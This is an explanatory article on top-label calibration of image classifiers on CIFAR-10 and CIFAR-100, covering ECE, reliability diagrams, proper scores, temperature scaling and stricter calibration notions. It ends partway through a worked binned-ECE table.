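# Top-label calibration error for image classifiers: what ECE measures and how it is estimated on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

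## Confidence scores and the CIFAR test sets

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. A neural network classifier also gives each class a probability. The class with the largest probability is the network's top label, and that probability is its confidence.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs, each with a confidence of 0.8. If about 80 of the labels are correct, the confidence matches the classifier's accuracy. If only 65 are correct, the classifier is overconfident. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the frequency of correct labels, and expected calibration error (ECE) is a widely used single-number summary of how far a classifier is from perfect calibration. Calibration matters when someone acts on the confidence as well as the label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss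 and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low.

Meteorologists studied the same problem long before neural network researchers did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for forecasts such as "70% chance of rain". The first nationwide programme of rain probabilities for the American public began in 1965, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the confidence scores of image classifiers of the time were mostly unreliable.

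### The images and how researchers divide them

Much of the evidence on calibration comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton built. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes both as labelled subsets of a larger collection called 80 million tiny images. Each has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

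The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap. "Truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks are in neither the automobile nor the truck class. CIFAR-100 has 100 finer classes in 20 groups of five, so a classifier has to tell a maple from an oak, a palm, a pine and a willow. It has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Both test sets are balanced, with 1,000 images per class in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Any per-class measurement on CIFAR-100 is therefore based on only 100 true examples of that class.

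Researchers usually need a third set of images for choices that they should not base on the training or test images. They commonly hold out 5,000 training images as a validation set, which leaves 45,000 for training. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used this split on CIFAR-10 to decide when to stop training. Guo and colleagues used it on both datasets and also used the validation set for recalibration, which means adjusting a trained network's probabilities with a function fitted on held-out images.

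Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, held out 5,000 validation images while they developed their network, then trained the final version on all 50,000 training images. This is sensible when the goal is the lowest error rate, but it leaves no unseen training images for recalibration. Researchers studying calibration therefore usually have to train their own copy of a published network on fewer images.

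### The networks

Five designs recur in the results. All but the last are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image.

- LeNet is a small network from the 1990s that Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs designed to read handwritten digits.
- ResNet, the design of He and colleagues, adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes networks of a hundred layers trainable.
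- Wide ResNet, from Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, has fewer layers than the deepest ResNets and more filters in each.
- DenseNet, the design of Huang and colleagues, passes to each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, side by side instead of summed.
- The vision transformer, from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model processes words.

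Accuracy rose a great deal over this series. The best of five 110-layer ResNets that He and colleagues trained mislabelled 6.43% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while the largest vision transformer mislabels 0.50%. The two networks differ in more than architecture, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained theirs on about 300 million other images. On the 10,000 test images, these error rates amount to 643 and about 50 mistakes. Fifty mistakes spread over all levels of confidence provide little evidence about calibration at any one level. CIFAR-100 provides more evidence, because the same transformer mislabels about 545 of its test images.

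### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and frog, might produce the logits 3, 1 and 0 for an image. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The top label is "cat" and the confidence is 0.844.

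Softmax guarantees that the probabilities are positive and sum to one, but not that 84.4% of the images with confidence 0.844 belong to their top label. That depends on the network and the images, so it has to be measured. The largest of $K$ probabilities cannot be smaller than $1/K$, so confidence is never below 0.1 on CIFAR-10 or 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, the usual picture of calibration, plots accuracy against confidence. To draw one, a researcher runs the classifier on the test images, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, for instance 0.8 to 0.9, and computes the average confidence and the fraction of predictions that are correct in each bin. If the 0.8 to 0.9 bin holds 400 predictions with an average confidence of 0.86, and 300 of them are correct, its bar is 0.75 high, which is 0.11 below the average confidence. The bars of a well-calibrated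 classifier follow the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence, and those of an overconfident classifier fall below it.

Guo and colleagues open with two reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100, one for a 5-layer LeNet and one for a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet labels 55% of the test images correctly and the ResNet 72%. Yet LeNet's average confidence is close to its accuracy, and its bars run roughly along the diagonal. The ResNet's average confidence is well above its accuracy, and its bars fall below the diagonal. Its ECE is 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet. The ResNet is still the better choice for a user who only wants correct labels, but its confidence scores are a misleading guide to which labels to doubt, at least until someone recalibrates it.

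A reliability diagram does not show the number of predictions in each bin, as Guo and colleagues point out, so they print a histogram of confidence above each diagram. Without the histogram, a reader cannot tell whether a large gap affects most of the test set or a handful of images, or how far to trust the height of a bar. One more correct prediction raises the bar by 5 percentage points in a bin of 20 predictions, but by only 0.02 points in a bin of 5,000.

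### Log loss and the Brier score

Two older measures judge the probabilities without any bins. Let $n$ be the number of test images, $y_i$ the true class of image $i$, and $\pi_{ik}$ the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ for that image. Log loss, which many papers call negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_{i,y_i}.$$

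The cross-entropy loss on an image depends only on the probability the classifier gives the true class. For an image with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for a third class, the loss is 0.17 if the animal is a cat and 2.17 if it is a dog. The loss on a single image can be arbitrarily large, because it grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero.

The Brier score uses squared differences and takes in every class. With $o_{ik}$ equal to 1 if image $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise,

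$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\pi_{ik} - o_{ik})^2.$$

The same image scores 0.04 if it shows a cat and 1.50 if it shows a dog, and the maximum score is 2. A second version of the Brier score uses only the top label, and squares the difference between its confidence and 1 if the label is correct or 0 if it is wrong. This version gives 0.02 and 0.71 for the same image, so published Brier scores are comparable only if they use the same formula.

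A classifier that gives every class the same probability has a log loss of 2.30 and a Brier score of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, and 4.61 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100.

Both measures are proper scores, meaning their expected value is lowest when the classifier reports the true probabilities. Networks can become overconfident even though they are usually trained to minimise log loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because a large network eventually labels almost all of its training images correctly. The easiest way to reduce the training loss further is then to raise the confidence, and the higher confidence carries over to test images that the network misclassifies.

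### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to shrink all the logits by a common factor. Temperature scaling divides them by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$\pi_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}.$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 4.48, 1.65 and 1.00, which sum to 7.13, so the probabilities are 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.629, and the top label is still "cat". Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. As $T$ grows, each probability approaches $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches zero, the confidence approaches 1.

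Temperature scaling never changes the top label, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, and softmax gives a larger probability to a larger logit. Accuracy therefore stays the same. For the 110-layer ResNet of Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut log loss from 1.50 to 1.04 and left test error at 27.83%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, among all methods that apply one linear transformation to the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes a predicted label.

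Researchers choose $T$ by minimising log loss on the validation set. In the three-class example, moving from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ raises the loss by 0.29 when the image shows a cat and lowers it by 0.71 when it shows a dog. Over many images with these same logits, all of them cats or dogs, $T = 2$ gives the lower average loss if fewer than about 70.5% are cats. Fitting $T$ balances these increases and decreases across all the validation images. The computation is easy because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

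Temperature scaling can still go wrong if the classifier labels every validation image correctly. Log loss then keeps falling as $T$ shrinks, so the fit drives $T$ toward zero and every confidence toward 1. Mattei and Loureiro warn of this for very small validation sets. Fitting $T$ on training images carries a similar risk because the network labels almost all of them correctly, which is the practical reason for keeping the 5,000 validation images out of training.

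Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter adjustment to test whether two-class probabilities were calibrated. They also show that the fitted temperature makes the average log loss on the validation set equal to the loss expected under the adjusted probabilities. A calibrated classifier meets this condition, but a classifier that is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others can also meet it.

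## What top-label calibration requires and what it leaves out

Top-label calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level separately, so overconfidence at one level cannot make up for underconfidence at another. Let $X$ be an image drawn at random, $Y$ its true class, $\hat{y}$ the classifier's top label and $\hat{p}$ its confidence. The classifier is top-label calibrated if, for every confidence $p$ that it produces,

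$$P(Y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p.$$

The left side is the accuracy of the predicted labels among images with confidence $p$. It is defined over all the images the classifier could be given, and a test set is only a sample of them.

### From many classes to two outcomes

The definition uses only two facts about a prediction: its confidence, and whether the label is right. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, use this to turn a problem with many classes into a binary one. Let $Z$ be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The condition becomes

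$$P(Z = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p,$$

which is the condition that a weather forecaster meets if it rains on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. Any method for checking rain forecasts therefore also works for confidence scores. A CIFAR-100 classifier produces a million probabilities for the 10,000 test images, but the check needs only 10,000 pairs, such as (0.84, right) and (0.63, wrong).

These pairs omit the predicted class, the true class when the label is wrong, and how the classifier divides the remaining probability. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle's classifier with three classes, "no creature", "person" and "animal". One output gives 0.9 to "no creature" and 0.1 to "person". Another gives 0.9 to "no creature" and 0.1 to "animal". Top-label calibration does not distinguish these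 outputs because their top label and confidence are the same, but the vehicle might need to respond to them differently.

### Three other notions of calibration

Other notions of calibration keep more of the output. Let $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K)$ be the full list of probabilities for an image.

| Notion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Top-label | $P(Y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$ for every $p$ |
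| Class-conditional top-label | $P(Y = k \mid \hat{y} = k, \hat{p} = p) = p$ for every $k$ and $p$ |
| Class-wise | $P(Y = k \mid \pi_k = p) = p$ for every $k$ and $p$ |
| Canonical | $P(Y = k \mid \pi = q) = q_k$ for every $k$ and every list $q$ |

Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for horse. Top-label calibration requires 60% of all predictions made with confidence 0.6 to be correct, whichever class is predicted. Class-conditional calibration requires the same accuracy among only the images predicted to be dogs with confidence 0.6. Class-wise calibration requires 60% of the images given 0.6 for dog to be dogs and 30% of those given 0.3 for cat to be cats, and likewise for every other class, whether or not that class is the top prediction. Canonical calibration requires that, among images given exactly this full list of probabilities, 60%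 are dogs, 30% are cats and 10% are horses.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that canonical calibration implies the other three conditions and that class-conditional calibration implies top-label calibration. Both results follow from the fact that when predicted probabilities match observed frequencies in each of several groups, they also match in the groups combined. For example, if 60% of predictions made at confidence 0.6 are correct within each predicted class, then 60% of all predictions made at confidence 0.6 are correct. The paper also shows that no other implication holds among the four conditions.

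In particular, class-wise calibration does not imply top-label calibration. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give a counterexample with 40 images and three classes:

| Images | Predicted probabilities | True members of each class | Confidence | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
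| 10 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 | 0.6 | 7 |

Twenty images have a predicted probability of 0.4 for class 1, and eight of them (40%) belong to that class. Predicted probabilities also match observed frequencies for every other class and probability. But among the 20 images with confidence 0.4, meaning that their top label has probability 0.4, the top label is correct for only seven (35%). The two groups differ because ten of the images with probability 0.4 for class 1 have class 2 as their top label.

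Silva Filho and colleagues call such cases rare and otherwise describe class-wise calibration as the stronger notion. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also ranks it above top-label calibration, and *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) calls it "stricter", but neither mentions the exception. The ranking is logically wrong, because a class-wise error of zero does not guarantee an ECE of zero.

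A classifier can satisfy all three weaker conditions and still fail canonical calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct one with six equally common outputs, all with confidence 0.6. When it assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to the three classes, the true frequencies are 0.7, 0 and 0.3. When it assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The confidence in class 1 is too low in the first case and too high in the second, and the errors cancel in every group used to check the weaker conditions.

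A classifier's confidence can also be calibrated when a different label would be right more often. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a classifier always gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while their true frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. It always predicts class 1, which is right 40% of the time, so it satisfies both top-label and class-conditional calibration. Predicting class 2 would be right 50% of the time. A confusion matrix, which counts the true classes for each predicted label, shows this kind of mistake.

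### Two meanings of "top-label"

Papers use different names for these notions. Guo and colleagues call top-label calibration "perfect calibration", and many later papers call it "confidence calibration". Kumar and colleagues call their measure of the same property "top-label calibration error", and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) treats "confidence" and "top-label" calibration as synonyms. However, Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, use "top-label calibration" only for the class-conditional notion. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) follows their usage.

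A paper's formula shows which notion of top-label calibration it uses. If the predicted class appears to the right of the conditioning bar along with the confidence, the notion is class-conditional. Gupta and Ramdas report a "top-label-ECE" of 0.118 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which is a class-conditional error. It is not comparable to the "top-label calibration error" of Kumar and colleagues, which pools all predicted classes and squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

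"Marginal calibration" is ambiguous too. Kumar and colleagues use it for class-wise calibration, while Resin and colleagues use it for a much weaker condition, that the average predicted probability of each class equals the frequency of that class. Canonical calibration is also called multiclass, joint, strong, or auto-calibration.

### How errors cancel between classes

Gupta and Ramdas object that top-label calibration can hold while the confidence is badly wrong for every predicted class. In their example, two kinds of patient are equally common, and a classifier predicts disease 1 for one kind and disease 2 for the other, always with confidence 0.6. The disease 1 predictions are correct 20% of the time and the disease 2 predictions 100% of the time.

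The accuracy at confidence 0.6 is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.6$. ECE, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy at that confidence, is therefore zero. The class-conditional error measures the gap separately for each predicted class before averaging:

$$0.5 \times |0.2 - 0.6| + 0.5 \times |1.0 - 0.6| = 0.4.$$

This classifier gives no patient a useful probability. When it predicts disease 1, the 0.6 is three times the actual chance that the prediction is right, and when it predicts disease 2, the 0.6 makes the diagnosis seem uncertain even though it is always right.

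Gupta and Ramdas prove that ECE never exceeds the class-conditional error. Let $g_k$ be the accuracy minus the confidence for predictions of class $k$ at a given confidence level, and $w_k$ the share of predictions at that level that are for class $k$. ECE uses $|\sum_k w_k g_k|$ and the class-conditional error uses $\sum_k w_k |g_k|$. The two errors differ only if, at some confidence level, the classifier is overconfident for some predicted classes and underconfident for others.

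The example also works with two classes. If diseases 1 and 2 are the only possibilities, the classifier is still top-label calibrated, but patients given a predicted probability of 0.6 for disease 1 have it only 20% of the time. This contradicts Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues, who both state that top-label, class-wise and canonical calibration are equivalent for binary problems. It agrees with Resin and colleagues, who list top-label calibration as strictly weaker even with two classes.

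### Class-conditional error on CIFAR-10

Gupta and Ramdas looked for the same pattern in real networks. They used a ResNet-50, a ResNet-110, a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet that Mukhoti and colleagues had trained to minimise the Brier score. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they sorted the test predictions by confidence into ten bins of equal width. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the overall accuracy was almost the same, but the accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. In the bin from 0.9 to 1, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.01, but it was about 0.05 for one predicted class.

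The contrast between 0.2 and 0.9 is probably based on very few images. Nearly 92% of the predictions fell in the top bin and none in the lowest, which leaves a little over 800 for the other eight bins. That averages about 100 per bin, or ten per predicted class, so a single image can change a class's accuracy in a bin by 10 percentage points. The paper is also inconsistent about the gap for the low-accuracy class, which is roughly 0.15 in an appendix but would be about 0.35 if the accuracy were 0.2. The 0.05 gap in the top bin is better supported, because the class with that gap accounts for roughly 8% of all test images.

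On CIFAR-10, the class-conditional error of the four networks was often two to three times their ECE. The ratio depended on the network and on the number of bins, which Gupta and Ramdas varied from 5 to 25. With 15 bins, the class-conditional error ranged from 0.023 to 0.029. Temperature scaling reduced it slightly for the two ResNets and did not change it for the other two networks. Large improvements would be surprising, because a single temperature raises or lowers confidence for every class together and so cannot correct overconfidence in some classes and underconfidence in others at the same time.

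The factor of two to three may not apply to other networks. Mukhoti and colleagues had found that training with the Brier score gave some of their best-calibrated networks, so ECE was already small. A network that is overconfident for every class could have a much larger ECE and a ratio close to one. The ratio also includes some chance variation, because the class-conditional estimate divides the same test images into ten times as many groups.

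### Does the user need the stricter condition?

The argument for class-conditional calibration is that a user sees both the label and the confidence, so the probability should be right for cases that share both. A patient given a 0.6 probability of disease D wants to know what share of patients with that same prediction have D. Top-label calibration gives only the share of correct diagnoses among all patients whose diagnosis has a probability of 0.6, whatever the disease. Gupta and Ramdas see "no apparent justification" for considering the confidence but ignoring the label.

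This is convincing for the patient, but it demands too much as a general principle. If a classifier displays all 100 probabilities, taking account of everything it reports means requiring canonical calibration, which Gupta and Ramdas themselves consider infeasible with more than a few classes. Users often see the image too, and taking account of that would require the true probability for each image, which nobody knows. Any workable notion of calibration therefore ignores some of the available information, and which information a user can safely ignore depends on the decision.

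*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) identifies the decision for which top-label calibration is exactly the right condition: whether to accept the label or answer "I don't know", when the losses are the same for every class. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0.5 for an "I don't know". In the two-disease example, a user who relies on the confidence of 0.6 expects to lose 0.4 per case by accepting the labels, so they accept them all and do lose 0.4 on average. Knowing the accuracy for each disease would still help, because the user would then accept only the predictions of disease 2 and lose 0.25 on average.

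When some mistakes are worse than others, the user needs more than the top label. Kumar and colleagues describe a diagnosis with a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, where the 10% may matter more. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) shows that if a classifier is canonically calibrated, a decision-maker can do no better on average than to treat its probabilities as true, however the mistakes are weighted.

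Top-label calibration is therefore a minimum requirement. A classifier that fails it also fails the class-conditional and canonical conditions, so a genuinely high ECE is a problem for almost any use. When ECE is low, the confidence can still be wrong for a particular class.

### The cost in data

The stricter conditions are also much harder to check. Measuring class-conditional error on CIFAR-100 with 15 bins requires dividing 10,000 test images among 1,500 groups, one for each combination of predicted class and bin. Each group has fewer than seven images on average, compared with 667 per bin when all classes are together. In a group of seven images with confidence 0.6, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap between accuracy and confidence of about 0.15 by chance, compared with about 0.015 in a group of 667.

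In practice, the top bin usually holds most of the predictions, so its groups contain more images than an even spread would give them, and the other groups contain fewer. If 60% of the predictions were in the top bin, the remaining 4,000 would fill 1,400 groups with about three images each. Estimating the accuracy in every group with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 96 images per group at a confidence of 0.6, or 144,000 test images in total.

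Gupta and Ramdas report class-conditional errors of 0.103 to 0.127 for CIFAR-100, four to five times the values they report for CIFAR-10. Chance gaps could account for much of this increase, so it is weak evidence that confidence really varies more from class to class on CIFAR-100.

The shortage of data also affects recalibration. Gupta and Ramdas recalibrated each predicted class separately, replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed in a small bin of validation images. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this lowered the class-conditional error from 0.025 to 0.020, but on CIFAR-100 it raised the error from 0.118 to 0.143. One CIFAR-100 class was the top label for only 31 of the 5,000 validation images, or about two for each of the 15 bins. They judged that the method needs at least 200 held-out images per class to be competitive, and a CIFAR-100 validation set of the usual size has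 about 50.

Canonical calibration is impractical to test on either dataset. According to *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, the number of images needed to tell a canonically calibrated classifier from a badly miscalibrated one grows exponentially with the number of classes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into three groups before drawing a reliability diagram for the full list of probabilities. Top-label calibration can be checked with one ordinary reliability diagram however many classes there are, which helps explain its popularity.

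### Calibrated but useless

Even a canonically calibrated classifier can be inaccurate. One that gives every CIFAR-10 image a probability of 0.1 for each class is perfectly calibrated, because each class makes up a tenth of the images. Whatever label it picks, its confidence is 0.1 and its accuracy is 10%. Kumar and colleagues give a two-class example, in which a classifier outputs 0.5 for every image in a collection that is half dogs and half cats.

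Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that calibrated classifiers are easy to construct. For any summary of an image, a classifier that gives each class its true frequency among images with that summary is canonically calibrated. If the summary contains no information, this is the constant classifier. If it distinguishes only animals from vehicles, the CIFAR-10 classifier gives 1/6 to each of the six animal classes for an animal image, and 1/4 to each of the four vehicle classes for a vehicle image. This classifier is perfectly calibrated, and its accuracy is 20%.

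Confidence can also be useless when the labels are good. The 110-layer ResNet of Guo and colleagues labels about 72% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. If it kept those labels but reported a confidence of 0.72 for every image, its ECE would be about zero, but a user could no longer tell which labels to doubt. As a prediction of whether each label is correct, this confidence is again constant at the base rate.

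### Calibration error and refinement error

Proper scores penalise these uninformative classifiers, because they measure more than calibration. Let $a(p)$ be the true accuracy at confidence $p$. The top-label version of the Brier score, the average of $(\hat{p} - Z)^2$, splits into two parts:

$$E[(\hat{p} - Z)^2] = E[(\hat{p} - a(\hat{p}))^2] + E[a(\hat{p})(1 - a(\hat{p}))].$$

The split works because $Z$ averages $a(p)$ among predictions with confidence $p$, so the cross term in the expanded square averages to zero. The first part is calibration error, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is refinement error, which is small when the accuracy at each confidence level is close to 0 or 1, so that confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

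For the classifier with a constant confidence of 0.72, the calibration error is zero and the refinement error is $0.72 \times 0.28 = 0.202$. Another calibrated classifier, with a confidence of 0.95 on half of the images and 0.49 on the rest, also has an accuracy of 72%, but its refinement error is only 0.149. ECE is zero for both classifiers, but the Brier score is lower for the second, which is more informative.

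In the two-disease example, the calibration error is zero and the refinement error is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If the classifier reported 0.2 for disease 1 and 1.0 for disease 2, the refinement error would fall to 0.08. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the class-conditional gap of 0.4. Errors that cancel between classes do not affect ECE but still raise the Brier score. A recalibration method that uses the predicted class could remove them.

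The same split into calibration error and refinement error exists for the full list of probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues trace it to a 1963 result by Sanders for the Brier score, which DeGroot and Fienberg extended to proper scores in general in 1983. In their example, a classifier gives four images the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and six images the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The true frequencies are 3/4, 1/4 and 0 in the first group and 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 in the second. The Brier score of 0.712 is the sum of a calibration error of 0.195 and a refinement error of 0.517. The log loss of 1.12 is the sum of a calibration error of 0.29 and a refinement error of 0.83.

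Replacing the probabilities in each group with the true frequencies would remove the calibration error and leave the refinement error unchanged. Temperature scaling cannot change the refinement error of the full list of probabilities either, because images with different probabilities before scaling still have different probabilities afterward. The drop in log loss that Guo and colleagues obtained by temperature scaling therefore came entirely from lower calibration error.

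## Expected calibration error: the L1 and L2 versions and the binned formula

ECE averages the size of the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. With $a(p)$ again standing for the true accuracy at confidence $p$, the gap is

$$g(p) = p - a(p).$$

The gap is positive where the classifier is overconfident and negative where it is underconfident. A classifier can have a different gap at every confidence, so a single score has to combine them. Kumar and colleagues and Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, both give a general formula with an exponent $r \ge 1$:

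$$L_r = \left(E\left[|g(\hat{p})|^r\right]\right)^{1/r}.$$

Papers usually call this the $L_p$ calibration error and write $p$ for the exponent. The average is over images, so a confidence that the classifier reports often counts for more than a rare one. Three versions are in use:

$$L_1 = E\left[|g(\hat{p})|\right], \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{E\left[g(\hat{p})^2\right]}, \qquad L_\infty = \max_p |g(p)|.$$

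$L_1$ is the population ECE. $L_\infty$ is the maximum calibration error, the largest gap at any confidence the classifier produces. $L_r$ approaches $L_\infty$ as $r$ grows.

### How the three versions compare

For any classifier, $L_1 \le L_2 \le L_\infty$. The left inequality holds because a variance cannot be negative. The variance of $|g|$ is

$$E[g^2] - \left(E|g|\right)^2 = L_2^2 - L_1^2 \ge 0.$$

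The right-hand inequality holds because no squared gap exceeds $L_\infty^2$, so the average squared gap cannot exceed it. All three versions are equal when the gap has the same size for every image.

Two classifiers with the same ECE can have very different $L_2$ errors. For example, classifier A might be overconfident by 0.02 on every image, while classifier B is overconfident by 0.2 on a tenth of the images and perfectly calibrated on the rest.

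| Classifier | $L_1$ (ECE) | $L_2$ | $L_2$ squared | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gap of 0.02 everywhere | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| B: gap of 0.2 on a tenth of images | 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.2 |

$L_2$ also has an upper limit. Since $g^2$ is never more than $L_\infty |g|$, averaging gives $L_2^2 \le L_\infty L_1$. This helps in comparing a paper that reports $L_1$ with one that reports $L_2$. For the 110-layer ResNet of Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the estimated ECE is 4.6% and the estimated maximum calibration error is 33.78%, so the $L_2$ error with the same bins must be between 4.6% and 12.5%.

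### The case for each version

ECE is the easiest version to interpret. An ECE of 0.02 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 2 percentage points on average. $L_2$ is harder to interpret, but it gives more weight to large gaps. Roelofs and colleagues chose it for their experiments because extremely poorly calibrated predictions "tend to be more harmful in applications".

A simple decision problem gives a reason to use each version. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and answering "I don't know" has a loss of $c$. A user who trusts the confidence accepts the label if $1 - p < c$, but the best rule is to accept it if $1 - a(p) < c$. The two rules disagree only when $c$ lies between $1 - p$ and $1 - a(p)$, an interval of length $|g(p)|$. If $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the user makes the wrong decision with probability $|g(p)|$, so ECE is the expected share of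 images on which the user decides wrongly. Each wrong decision adds an average loss of $|g(p)|/2$, so the average added loss per image is $L_2^2/2$.

Users of classifiers A and B would both decide wrongly on 2% of images. The average extra loss would be 0.0002 per image for A and 0.002 for B, because a wrong decision about B's predictions adds ten times as much loss on average. But a real user usually has one particular $c$. Someone who accepts only labels with confidence above 0.95 needs to know whether that threshold is in the right place, and neither average gives the gap at 0.95.

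The square of $L_2$, unlike ECE, is the calibration part of the top-label Brier score, so perfect recalibration would lower that score by 0.0004 for A and by 0.004 for B. Known methods can also correct most of the squared version's statistical bias. But squaring also gives more weight to large gaps that arise by chance in small groups of images.

The maximum is meant for high-risk uses, where even one badly miscalibrated confidence level could be dangerous. It ignores how many images have that confidence, which makes it very hard to estimate.

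A reported $L_2$ calibration error may be the root or the square. Kumar and colleagues define calibration error as the root, but their estimators and some of their plots use the square. An $L_2$ error of 0.02 becomes 0.0004 when squared, which could be mistaken for almost perfect calibration. Squaring also changes percentage improvements. Kumar and colleagues report a 35% lower calibration error for their recalibration method on CIFAR-10, citing a plot of the squared error. If the 35% applies to the square, the root fell by only 19%.

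Abbreviations are another trap. "MCE" usually means maximum calibration error, but Kumar and colleagues use it for marginal (class-wise) calibration error.

### The binned formula

Nobody can compute the population errors directly, because the true accuracy at each confidence is unknown. A network gives almost every test image a slightly different confidence, and the observed accuracy of a single image is either 0 or 1. The usual solution is to group images with similar confidences, as in a reliability diagram:

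1. Run the classifier on the $n$ test images. For each image, record the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and whether the label is right ($Z_i = 1$) or wrong ($Z_i = 0$).
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each bin $m$, count the predictions, $n_m$, and compute their average confidence, $\text{conf}_m$, and the fraction that are right, $\text{acc}_m$.
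4. Take the absolute difference between $\text{conf}_m$ and $\text{acc}_m$, and average these differences over the bins with weights $n_m/n$.

The result is binned ECE. Squaring the differences before averaging, then taking the root, gives the binned $L_2$ error:

$$\widehat{L}_1 = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right|, \qquad \widehat{L}_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right)^2}.$$

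Empty bins have zero weight, so they add nothing to the error. The binned maximum is the largest difference among the non-empty bins. The inequalities between the three versions still hold, because the bin weights add up to one.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 test images and five bins of equal width.

| Bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap | Weight × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
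| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 500 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.00050 |
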